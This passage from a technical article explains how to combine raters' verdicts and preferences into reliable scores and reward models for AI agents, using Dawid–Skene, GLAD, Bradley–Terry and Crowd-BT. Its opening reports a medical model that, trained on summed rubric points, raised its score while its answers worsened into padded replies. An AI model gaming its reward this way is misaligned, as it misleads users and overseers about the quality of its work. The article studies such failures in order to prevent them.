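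*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes what can happen without a veto. The researchers trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's score on such rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. A reminder to drink fluids could earn as many points as the right decision about urgent care, and it was much easier to produce.

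The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that each group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it, which recovered a third of the loss. A version that also let a serious fault cancel a group's points reached 36.8, well below the untrained model. The judge in these tests was a language model and the answers were text, so the size of the effect may differ for robots or web agents.

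These results seem to conflict with those of Lv and colleagues, whose strict rule did worse than a plain sum. One difference is that the medical study still added up points across groups, so a mistaken judgment lost the model only that group's points. The two teams also measured success differently. One of Lv and colleagues' three tests was HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose ordinary score rose in the medical study while the answers got worse.

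A veto also magnifies raters' errors. If a task has five mandatory requirements and a single rater judges each correctly 90% of the time, that rater will veto 41% of flawless attempts. If three such raters vote on each requirement before the veto applies, they will reject 13%. In the red cup episode, one of the three raters thought the robot had touched the plate. If the team applied the veto to each rater's score separately, that rater would give the robot zero. If the raters voted on the plate requirement first, the robot would pass it.

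## How can raters' reliability be estimated without an answer key?

Most of the voting rules so far count every rater equally. A careful rater should count for more than a careless one, but a team often doesn't know which raters are careful. Reference episodes would show this, but settling their verdicts takes a lot of work, so there are never many. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' reliability from the ordinary verdicts. They worked with patient records in which different observers had noted the same facts and nobody could look up the true answer.

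### What agreement reveals

Suppose that each rater $j$ gives the right verdict with probability $p_j$, on successes and failures alike, and that the raters err independently. Raters A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $P_{AB}$ is their agreement rate, then

$$2P_{AB}-1 = (2p_A-1)(2p_B-1)$$

Three raters give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and the solution for A is

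$$2p_A-1=\sqrt{\frac{(2P_{AB}-1)(2P_{AC}-1)}{2P_{BC}-1}}$$

Suppose A agrees with B on 75% of episodes and with C on 75%, while B and C agree on only 62.5%. Without using any true verdicts, the formula gives A an accuracy of 100%, and the matching formulas for B and C give 75%. A's estimate is highest because B and C each agree with A more often than with each other.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Raters are rarely equally good at recognising successes and failures, so the full model gives each rater two rates. Let $S_j$ be the share of true successes that rater $j$ passes, and $F_j$ the share of true failures that rater $j$ fails. The agent's true success rate is $r$, and the true verdict $z_i$ on each episode $i$ is unknown. With more than two possible verdicts, each rater instead has a table of how often they give each verdict for each true verdict.

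The likelihood is the probability of all the verdicts the team collected, for given values of these unknowns. An episode could be a success or a failure, so its probability is a sum of two terms:

$$L=\prod_i\Bigl[\,r\prod_j S_j^{\,y_{ij}}(1-S_j)^{1-y_{ij}}+(1-r)\prod_j F_j^{\,1-y_{ij}}(1-F_j)^{y_{ij}}\Bigr]$$

The inner products run over the raters who judged episode $i$. Multiplying their probabilities is justified only if the raters' verdicts are independent given the true verdict. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption.

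If a team knew each rater's error rates, it could combine any set of votes with Bayes' rule. Suppose rater A is right 95% of the time and raters B and C 60%, on successes and failures alike. A says the agent failed, and the other two say it succeeded. If the episode is a success, these verdicts have probability 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. If it is a failure, they have probability 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. With even prior odds, the probability of success is 0.018 / 0.170, or about 11%, so A's verdict outweighs the other two.

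The prior odds also matter. If the agent succeeds 89% of the time, the same three verdicts leave a 49% probability that it succeeded in this episode.

On a logarithmic scale, each rater's vote has a fixed weight. For a rater with the same accuracy $p$ on successes and failures, the weight is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.94 for A and 0.41 for B and C. A's vote therefore counts for slightly more than seven votes like B's.

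Having two rates per rater matters when a rater is strict. Suppose a rater passes only 60% of true successes ($S_j=0.60$) but fails 98% of true failures ($F_j=0.98$). A success verdict from this rater multiplies the odds of success by 0.60 / 0.02, or 30. A failure verdict multiplies the odds of failure by only 0.98 / 0.40, or about 2.5. A rater who fails every episode without watching has $S_j=0$ and $F_j=1$, so their verdicts leave the odds unchanged. The method is therefore also a useful check on raters who don't watch the episodes.

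### One round of estimation

A team that knew the true verdicts could count each rater's errors, and a team that knew the error rates could work out the probable verdicts. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts with a guess at the verdicts and then alternates between the two calculations. Let $\mu_i$ be the current estimate of the probability that episode $i$ is a success. A common starting value is the share of raters who passed it. Each round has two steps:

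1. Re-estimate the raters and the success rate, counting episode $i$ as $\mu_i$ of a success and $1-\mu_i$ of a failure:

$$S_j=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i\mu_i},\qquad F_j=\frac{\sum_i(1-\mu_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i(1-\mu_i)},\qquad r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mu_i$$

2. Recalculate every $\mu_i$ from the new rates with Bayes' rule, as in the example of the overruled majority.

The sums for $S_j$ and $F_j$ cover only the episodes that rater $j$ judged. Suppose three raters judged the same 32 attempts at putting a tissue roll in a tub.

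| Verdicts of A, B, C | Episodes | Starting estimate of success | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, pass | 9 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| pass, pass, fail | 3 | 67% | 83% | 94% |
| pass, fail, pass | 3 | 67% | 83% | 94% |
| pass, fail, fail | 1 | 33% | 26% | 55% |
| fail, pass, pass | 1 | 67% | 74% | 45% |
| fail, pass, fail | 3 | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| fail, fail, pass | 3 | 33% | 17% | 6% |
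| fail, fail, fail | 9 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

At the start, the estimates for all 32 episodes add up to 16 successes, so $r$ is 0.5. The estimates for the 16 episodes that A passed add up to 13.3, so $S_A$ is 13.3 / 16, or 83%. The same calculation gives 79% for B and C. Because the table is symmetrical, each rater's $F_j$ equals their $S_j$.

The team then recalculates each episode's probability of success. If only A passed an episode, its odds of success are (0.83 / 0.17) × (0.21 / 0.79)², or about 0.35, which is a probability of 26%. This is lower than the initial 33% because A does not yet look much better than the other raters.

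A's estimated accuracy rises in each later round, reaching 94% after the fifth, while the estimates for B and C fall to 78%. In the fifth round, the estimated probability that the episode only A passed is a true pass rises above 50%, so the method overrules the majority. Further rounds move A towards 100% and B and C towards 75%, but ever more slowly, in keeping with Dawid and Skene's description of EM as "slow but sure".

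No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but EM can still stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, suggest running it from several starting points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, instead calculate a starting point from patterns in the raters' joint answers, and prove that EM from there approaches the truth at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

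### Episodes that are hard to judge

The basic model treats every episode as equally hard. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each item. In their model, called GLAD, the probability that rater $j$ is right about episode $i$ is

$$P(y_{ij}=z_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_j e_i}}$$

where $g_j$ is the rater's ability and $e_i$, always positive, says how easy the episode is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time if $e_i$ is 1, but only 55% of the time if it is 0.1. Zero ability means guessing, and negative ability means that the rater tends to give the wrong answer.

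The team tested this in a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Everyone got the easy images right. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper gives the ratio as 25 good labellers to one bad, but a majority of such labellers would make almost no errors, so the ratio was presumably the other way round.)

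Accounting for image difficulty helps here because easy images make bad labellers look more reliable than they are on hard ones. Bad labellers are right 77% of the time across all images, so a good labeller's vote seems to be worth about three of theirs. But only the hard images are in dispute, and on those a good labeller's vote is worth about 18 of theirs.

GLAD gives each rater only one ability score, so it cannot represent a strict rater whose success verdicts are stronger evidence than their failure verdicts. It is therefore a doubtful choice when raters differ mainly in strictness.

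### Learning from the recording as well

Raykar and colleagues trained a classifier while estimating the raters' reliability. They replaced the single success rate $r$ with a prediction for each item, based on its measured features. For the tissue roll, a feature could be the final distance between the roll and the tub. The prediction counts like one more rater's vote, which helps most on episodes that few people have judged. They retrained the classifier in each round on the current $\mu_i$.

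They tested the method on 2,115 regions of mammograms whose true labels were known from biopsies, with five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. They measured the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random cancer gets a higher score than a random harmless region. The classifier scored 0.913 when trained with this method, 0.882 when trained on majority votes and 0.915 when trained on the biopsy results. In another comparison, estimating the labels first and then training the classifier gave 0.884, against 0.905 for doing both together.

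For agents, this is close to training a reward model and judging its raters in one procedure. The risk is that a classifier trained on verdicts can learn any mistake that most raters share. If most raters pass episodes in which the gripper stops above the bell, the classifier will predict success for such episodes and lower the estimated reliability of the one careful rater who fails them.

### Raters with few verdicts

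Suppose a new rater has judged two true successes and passed both. The raw estimate of $S_j$ is 100%, so a failure verdict from this person would count as proof that the episode failed. Raykar and colleagues prevent this with a prior, which works like adding imaginary verdicts to each rater's record. If the prior adds eight correct verdicts and two wrong ones on true successes, the new rater's estimate becomes 10 / 12, or 83%. For a rater who has passed 190 of 200 true successes, the same prior lowers the estimate only from 95% to 198 / 210, or 94%.

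A team can give raters it trusts a larger starting credit of correct answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark that asks what can be seen and heard in video clips, gave its in-house experts the equivalent of 50 correct answers because they had no record with the other annotators.

Graded scores require even more data, because on a five-point scale the Dawid–Skene table has 25 cells for each rater. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses five numbers per rater instead. One measures how closely the rater's scores follow an item's underlying quality, and the other four mark where on that quality scale the rater moves from one score to the next. A prior pulls the first number towards zero unless the data support a higher value, so an uninformative rater has less influence.

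### Where the method fails

The likelihood stays the same if success and failure change places. The data in the tissue-roll table fit equally well whether A is always right and B and C are right 75% of the time, or A is always wrong and B and C are right 25% of the time. If the method starts from the vote shares, it picks the sensible version as long as most raters do better than chance. If most of them misunderstood the task, it will confidently return the reversed answer. A single rater who reads the form backwards does little harm, because the method detects the pattern and reverses that person's verdicts. Whitehill and colleagues found that GLAD did this with simulated hostile labellers, while the accuracy of majority voting fell steeply.

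Estimation also requires several raters to judge the same episodes. Two raters can produce four combinations of verdicts, which give three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns, so many different solutions fit equally well. Three raters give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough to find the rates but not to test whether the raters err independently. Four raters give fifteen frequencies for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal a problem. An episode with one rater contributes almost nothing, so most of DeepMind's Playhouse dataset would be of little use for estimating raters' reliability this way.

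When successes are rare, the estimate of $S_j$ is unstable. If an agent succeeds on 5% of episodes and a rater has judged 200, about ten of those are true successes, so changing one of those ten verdicts moves the estimate by about ten percentage points. The estimate of $F_j$ rests on about 190 episodes and is much steadier.

Shared errors do more damage here than in a plain vote. Suppose A is right 95% of the time, and B and C are right only 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same person trained them. B and C agree on every episode, and A agrees with each of them on 68%. From these rates, the square-root formula gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 68%. A majority vote would also side with B and C, but Dawid–Skene would assign near-certainty to their wrong verdicts and underestimate the accuracy of the best rater.

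In the same way, the model gives lower reliability estimates to a minority that applies a stricter standard. Suppose five raters judge the agent that drops the tissue roll and then recovers it. Three call this a success, and two call it a failure because of the drop. If such recoveries make up a fifth of what the majority calls successes, the two strict raters appear to miss a fifth of all successes. Say the lenient raters are estimated to label 95% of successes and 95% of failures correctly, and the strict raters 76% and 95%. With even prior odds, the model then puts the probability that a recovered drop is a success at 99.8%. With three strict raters and two lenient ones, it would be about as certain that a recovered drop is a failure.

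*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tests Dawid–Skene on two sets of safety ratings, one with 990 items and the other with 350. Between 58 and 123 people had rated each item as safe or unsafe, and Kohli applied the method to samples of up to 20 ratings per item. Dawid–Skene was more than 99% certain of its label for 92% of items in one set and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised a safe item only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli argues that the method mistook legitimate disagreement for incompetence. With ten ratings per item in the smaller set, its estimated probabilities were 13 times further from the full panel's split than the raw vote shares were, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

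As Kohli points out, that comparison measures Dawid–Skene against the panel's split, so it cannot show that the split is right and Dawid–Skene wrong. If there is a true answer, the model's near-certainty may be justified. But the model assumes from the start that there is one, and its output can't be used to distinguish a careless rater from one who reads the instruction differently.

### Reference episodes as anchors

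To use reference episodes in EM, the team fixes $\mu_i$ at 1 or 0 for each episode with a settled verdict and updates $\mu_i$ only for the rest. If the reference episodes carry enough weight, this rules out the reversed solution, because raters who do better than chance on them cannot come out worse than chance overall. Reference episodes also connect raters who have never judged the same ordinary episodes.

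The VGGSounder team had five people independently annotate the same subset, and used their errors on it as starting values for the annotators' error rates. Trusted annotations can make even two raters usable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as raters to classify code comments. It started EM from 400 human annotations and added a prior that favoured correct answers. With only two raters, the result must depend heavily on those annotations and that prior.

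A small set of reference episodes does not correct for shared errors, because the ordinary episodes outnumber it. Suppose B and C, the raters with identical mistakes, each judge 1,000 ordinary episodes and 100 reference episodes. They get 70 of the 100 reference episodes right, but EM still counts them as right on nearly all of the ordinary ones. It therefore estimates their accuracy at about 97%, when it is really 70%.

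It is safer to calculate each rater's accuracy on the reference episodes alone and compare it with the EM estimate. The 27-point gap here is strong evidence that the raters share errors or that the reference episodes differ from the rest. The team can then fix the raters' rates at their reference values and run only the EM step that calculates the verdicts. This takes more reference episodes than teams might expect. A rater who passes 45 of 50 true successes has an estimated $S_j$ of 90%, plus or minus about eight points, and estimating $F_j$ with the same precision requires another 50 true failures.

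Anchor episodes can settle a disagreement about strictness only if they include the disputed cases. If the team counts a recovered drop as a success and some anchor episodes show one, the strict raters' low $S_j$ correctly measures how far they depart from the team's rule. If the anchor episodes are all clear-cut, the strict raters will score well on them, and the model will still adopt the larger group's verdict on drops.

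### How much better than a majority vote?

The next table compares the method and later methods based on it with a plain vote or average. AUC here is the probability that a truly positive item gets a higher combined score than a truly negative one. Ahn measured the rank correlation between the combined scores of five language models and human ratings.

| Source | What the raters judged | Measure | Plain vote or average | Model of the raters |
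|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehill and colleagues | 160 photographs of smiles | Accuracy | 71.9% | 78.1% (GLAD) |
| Raykar and colleagues | Mammograms, five simulated radiologists | AUC | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| Raykar and colleagues | Breast scans, four real radiologists | AUC | 0.937 | 0.944 |
| Ahn | 1,600 news summaries | Rank correlation | 0.521 | 0.555 (Dawid–Skene) |
| Ahn | 50 news summaries | Rank correlation | 0.526 | 0.529 (Dawid–Skene) |
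| Ahn | 50 translated segments | Rank correlation | 0.402 | 0.399 (Dawid–Skene) |

The gains are larger when raters differ more. The smile task asked anonymous online workers whether a smile was genuine or merely social, which was hard even for trained experts. The real radiologists differed less from one another, and modelling them improved the estimated truth by less than 0.01. That comparison covered only 75 lesions, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

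Simulations show the same thing, with larger differences. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting. The simulated panel had five experts, five mediocre raters and two who were worse than chance. Without those two, the gain shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. It grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, because majority voting doesn't correct for a bias that raters share. The simulated raters erred independently, so real panels would probably gain less.

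The number of items also affects how well Dawid–Skene works. Ahn drew 30 random panels of five models and gave each panel only 50 items. On all three datasets, Dawid–Skene did worse on average than the simple mean of the scores. With 200 items, it beat the mean by at most 0.005 on two datasets and was slightly behind on the third. Ahn's own method matched or beat the mean at every item count, though often by less than 0.01.

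With even prior odds, one of three raters can overrule the other two only if their vote weighs more than the other two combined. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, which is not enough to overrule two who are right 80% of the time, whose combined weight is 2.8. If all three raters are close to the 90% average that DeepMind measured on its reference episodes, the weighted verdicts will nearly always match the majority.

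Even then, the method is useful when successes are rare and the threshold must therefore be stricter. It estimates the success rate $r$ and the raters' error rates from the data, so the team doesn't have to choose the threshold itself.

Ahn offers a way to predict, before anyone makes an answer key, how much weighting raters unequally will improve on the plain mean. The method calculates each rater's average rank correlation with the others, then divides the spread of these averages by their mean. Over 60 random panels, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the improvement on one dataset and 0.61 on another. A low ratio means that all the raters agree with the others about equally well, so unequal weights can help little. The ratio would also be low if all the raters made the same mistakes.

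According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), majority voting still predominated in practice, although models with a table for each rater work well when labels are few or poor. I think majority voting is defensible for a small, trained team with three verdicts per episode. The case for Dawid–Skene is stronger with a large pool of raters who vary in reliability and each judge hundreds of episodes. None of the comparisons in the table involved people judging agents, so it is still unclear how much such raters usually vary.

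### Choosing what to rate next

The estimates can also help decide which rater should judge an episode next. For example, the episode that A failed and B and C passed has an 11% chance of being a success. Another pass from a rater like B would raise this to only 15%, and it would take six such passes to change the combined verdict. A single pass from a second rater as good as A would raise it to 69%. Another verdict on this episode is therefore worth collecting only from a strong rater.

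A strong rater may still be more useful on another episode. On this one, a second 95% rater raises the chance of a correct final verdict from 89% to 95%. On an episode at 50%, the same rater raises it to 95%, and a 60% rater raises it to 60%. If an episode is at 99%, even a failure verdict from the strong rater leaves it at 84%, so one more verdict cannot change the result. A team with a fixed budget would send its best raters to the evenly balanced episodes and stop rating the near-certain ones.

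If the best raters get only hard episodes, they will make more mistakes than colleagues who get easy ones, and a model that ignores episode difficulty will underestimate their reliability. Giving every rater a random share of ordinary episodes keeps the comparison fair. Extra verdicts can also fail to settle an ambiguous episode. If raters disagree about whether a cup a metre away is "near", the estimate may stay around 50% however many people watch, so the team needs a limit on verdicts per episode, after which somebody examines the instruction instead.

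*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) applied selective rating while an agent was still learning. After each attempt, the program picked the actions with the most uncertain estimates. Several trainers marked each action right or wrong, and the program updated its estimate of each trainer's reliability as the marks came in. It then combined the marks, weighted by reliability, with what the agent had learned from the ordinary reward. Advise, an earlier algorithm that the method built on, required its single trainer's reliability to be specified in advance.

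Agents trained with marks on uncertain actions learned faster in most tests, including simple games such as Pacman and a simulation of blood sugar control in diabetes. The paper describes these results as preliminary. The trainers were also simulated, and a previously trained agent supplied the right answers, so the trainers' errors followed a known pattern. The method chooses which actions to ask about but not which trainer to ask, although its reliability estimates would be a natural basis for that choice.

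The same model works for preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) replaces success and failure with "first is better", "second is better" and "tie".

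## How are conflicting preferences turned into a reward model?

Estimating raters' reliability can settle which of two episodes was better, but only for pairs that somebody compared. An agent in training produces many thousands of new attempts, and each one needs a numerical score. Most reward models turn raters' choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

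### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose every episode has a hidden strength, and the odds that a rater prefers episode A to episode B are the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 1.5 and B has strength 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and raters choose A 60% of the time. Writing each strength as $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the episode's score, turns the ratio into a difference:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}}=\sigma(u_A-u_B),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

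If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that raters choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. A reward model is a neural network that calculates the score $u$ from the recording. Training adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible, and the network can then score episodes that nobody has compared.

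The same formula can rank whole agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, had two anonymous agents attempt a user's task on identical virtual computers and asked the user which did better. They fitted one score per agent to 2,201 such votes and scaled the scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, a 3–2 split corresponds to a 70-point gap. The top two agents, both 2025 models from Anthropic, were 27 points apart, so users would prefer the leader only about 54% of the time.

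Scores also relate episodes that raters haven't compared directly. If A beats B by three votes to two and B beats C by the same margin, each score gap is 0.41, so the gap between A and C is 0.81 and raters should choose A 69% of the time. If raters do compare A with C and choose C by three to two, the votes form a cycle, and the best fit gives all three episodes the same score.

Preferences show only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so no particular score separates success from failure. If two robots both fail to get a block out of a box, the one that came closer gets the higher score, but only a rater's verdict on each attempt can show that both failed.

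### What a split vote does to the scores

Let $v$ be the share of raters who prefer A, and $d$ the gap $u_A-u_B$. Training minimises the loss

$$L=-v\ln\sigma(d)-(1-v)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d)-v$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the vote share:

$$d=\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

A 3–2 split gives a score gap of $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, and a 4–1 split gives 1.39. For a 5–0 vote, $v$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores apart without limit.

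A soft label uses the vote share as the training target. Many teams instead round a split vote to a full win for the majority, which sets $v$ to 1 and makes a 3–2 vote indistinguishable from a 5–0 vote. For a 3–2 vote, the rounded label pushes two equal scores apart five times as hard as the soft label does. Once the gap passes 0.41, the soft label pulls the scores back together while the rounded label keeps pushing them apart.

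Training on each of the five votes separately has the same effect as training on the soft label, because the five losses add up to $5L$. A team with only one rater per pair can therefore still benefit from disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer a neat placement to a fast one across many similar pairs, the network will learn a reward gap near 0.41, unless it is large enough to memorise each pair.

An unlimited gap between two scores overstates the evidence from five votes. If each rater had an 80% chance of choosing A, five raters would be unanimous for A about a third of the time. The gap between whole groups of episodes also grows for as long as training lasts if raters unanimously prefer every success to every failure. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, prevent this by adding an imaginary item and giving every real item one win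 and one loss against it. If there are only two episodes and the imaginary results count as much as real votes, a 5–0 vote gives a gap of 2.2 and a 3–2 vote gives a gap of 0.34.

Whether to keep the split depends on what caused it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because a classifier outputs probabilities, so its training target should be probabilities too. When annotators disagree systematically, their split estimates those probabilities much better than any single vote. This argument is convincing if two of five raters hold a different but reasonable view. If those two clicked the wrong button, the soft label understates how much better A is, and five votes alone can't show which happened.

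Soft labels also have a limit that better data won't remove. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that Bradley–Terry can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. A gap of 0.41 may mean that all the raters find A slightly better, or that three find it much better because it put the tissue roll in the tub quickly and two find it much worse because it dropped the roll on the way.

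Fang and colleagues instead give each item an average score $r$ and a spread $s$, so that a divisive item has a large spread:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preferences alone cannot determine both the averages and the spreads. Raters choose A 60% of the time if the averages differ by 0.36 and both spreads are 1, but also if the averages differ by 1.07 and both spreads are 3. To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each item, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 90% of raters would put an episode above the low bar and 30% above the high bar. Then its average must be 0.71 and its spread 0.55.

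This method beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training on four text preference datasets. The coarse labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so some of the improvement may be due to information already in those models. For agents, raters could supply such labels themselves, since "not a disaster" and "success" are natural thresholds.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses crowdsourced preferences between recordings of simulated robots, in which annotators contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. It trains four reward models jointly with a network that sets how much each contributes to an episode's score. This method had the best average result in each of three groups of tasks, though not on every task. Because the mixture depends on the episode and not on the rater, the method can score a walking robot by different criteria from a robot arm, but it still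 gives a single score difference for a pair of recordings on which two raters disagree.

### Comparing moments within one episode

DeepMind's 2022 work on the Playhouse was an early use of the Bradley–Terry model for agents that follow instructions. Whole episodes were too different to compare, so the team compared moments within the same episode.

Raters went through each recording and marked a plus at moments when the solver completed the instruction or came closer to completing it, and a minus when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a plus, while wandering into another room or knocking things over earned a minus. Random remarks also earned a minus, but a relevant question, such as which of two balls the setter meant, earned a plus. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690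 episodes. Episodes had 1.2 raters on average, so at most about a fifth of them can have had more than one.

The reward model learned its running value $U$ by comparing two moments of one episode at a time, and training depended on the marks between them:

- If there were only pluses, training pushed the later value above the earlier one, with the Bradley–Terry loss for a 1–0 vote.
- If there were only minuses, it pushed the earlier value above the later one.
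- If there were no marks, it penalised the squared difference, which kept the value steady.
- If there were both pluses and minuses, the team ignored the pair.

In the tissue roll episode, the agent picks up the roll, drops it, picks it up again and puts it in the tub. The marks for these actions are plus, minus, plus and plus, and they divide the episode into five stretches. Of the ten possible pairs of stretches, five have marks of only one sign between them. The other five, including the pair of first and last stretches, have both signs between them, so the model doesn't learn directly from this episode that a roll in the tub is better than an untouched one. It has to learn that from episodes in which the agent dropped nothing.

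With so few second raters, most of the pairs the rule ignores must come from one person who saw progress and then a mistake, rather than from raters who disagreed. Conflict between raters entered the model through separate episodes. If one rater marked a detour as a mistake and another let a similar detour pass in a different episode, the network had to find a value that fit both judgments.

The team also created failures by replacing the instruction with one from another episode, or the solver's words with someone else's, in a third of cases. These swaps almost always made the behaviour wrong. The team also tried a model that predicted the marks directly instead of comparing moments. Agents trained with it improved on imitation but did significantly worse than those trained on comparisons.

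To train the agent, the team recreated the starting state of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's instructions while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't answer questions, so the agent had little chance to learn when asking would help, even though raters gave credit for asking.

The resulting agent outperformed agents trained by imitation alone. On the programmed test "Put X next to Y", agents trained by imitation alone stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. Raters also judged ten attempts at each of 162 difficult scenarios, and the agent outscored even an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. With live setters, its 89% success rate, reported earlier, was significantly higher than the rate for imitation alone. Agents trained on programmed rewards did well on the programmed tests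 but badly when people judged them.

The team repeated the process for tower-building instructions. It collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent, collected 66,000 more episodes with that one, and trained again. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people on the test.

These results support the procedure as a whole over imitation, but no experiment in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* varied the rule for mixed marks. According to the paper, an agent may avoid a step that often earns a minus, even when it is the only way to reach the goal, because every mark counts the same and raters tend to mark what is visible at that moment.

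### Raters of unequal reliability

So far every rater's vote has counted equally. Chen and colleagues' model, Crowd-BT, gives each rater $j$ a reliability $\eta_j$, the probability that the rater reports the true preference instead of its opposite:

$$P_j(\text{A preferred to B})=\eta_j\,\sigma(d)+(1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(-d)$$

With a reliability of 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 chooses A half the time, however far apart the two scores are, so their votes have no effect on the scores. A rater with a reliability of 0 always reports the opposite of their preference, perhaps because they misread the form, and the model counts their vote for A as a vote for B.

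The reward gap estimated from a split vote depends on how reliable the raters are. If all five raters have a reliability of 0.9, a 3–2 vote gives a gap of 0.51, compared with 0.41 if they never make errors, because errors explain part of the split. If their reliability is only 0.6, the gap grows without limit, because such raters would be expected to split 3–2 when one episode is plainly better. If the three who chose A have a reliability of 0.6 and the two who chose B have 0.95, the best fit puts B ahead.

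Chen and colleagues estimate both the scores and the raters' reliabilities from the votes, alternating between the two much as Dawid and Skene did with verdicts and error rates. They start by treating every rater as fully reliable, which works if the average rater does better than chance. If many raters may do worse than chance, it is safer to start from a few pairs with known answers. By also choosing which pair to show to which rater next, they reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labelling cost. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses a different model of how raters choose and proves that the estimates converge.

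In Crowd-BT a careless rater errs on easy pairs too. A different kind of rater recognises large differences but misses small ones, and a model of that rater multiplies the gap by a personal trust value $\beta_j$:

$$P_j(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma(\beta_j d)$$

A rater with a trust value of 0.5 chooses the better episode 62% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 6. A Crowd-BT rater with a reliability of 0.9 does so 68% of the time at a gap of 1, but never more than 90% of the time at any gap. A negative trust value again describes a rater who tends to choose the worse episode.

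Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learned such trust values together with a reward model while training simulated robots. They used four simulated raters, one of whom always reversed the right answer. Each rater judged different pairs, so majority voting was impossible. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a goal, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. A standard method that trusted all four raters equally stayed near zero. When the unreliable rater answered at random instead, every method learned something and the differences between methods were smaller.

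A reversed rater can be more useful than a random one, because the model can flip their answers. On a walking task with only 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two random raters and one reversed rater led to a score of 533. Replacing the reversed rater with a third random one led to a score of 263.

Like Dawid–Skene, the method cannot distinguish the right solution from its mirror image, in which every score and every trust value is reversed. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores equal and all raters equally trusted, so the larger group determines the direction. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, but in none with one reliable rater and three reversed ones. Starting from large random scores reduced the success rate with three reliable raters to 36%.

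All these raters were simulated, and people who consistently answer backwards are probably rare. A more likely problem is a rater who agrees with the others about most episodes but ranks a recovered drop lower than they do. A single trust value can only reduce that rater's weight on every pair.

### Weighting pairs by consensus

Huang and colleagues' Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), from July 2026, uses reliability to decide both which response won and how much the pair should count. The experiments train text assistants with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods. DPO has no separate reward model. It bases an answer's score on how much likelier the assistant has become to give it than before training, and its loss has the Bradley–Terry form.

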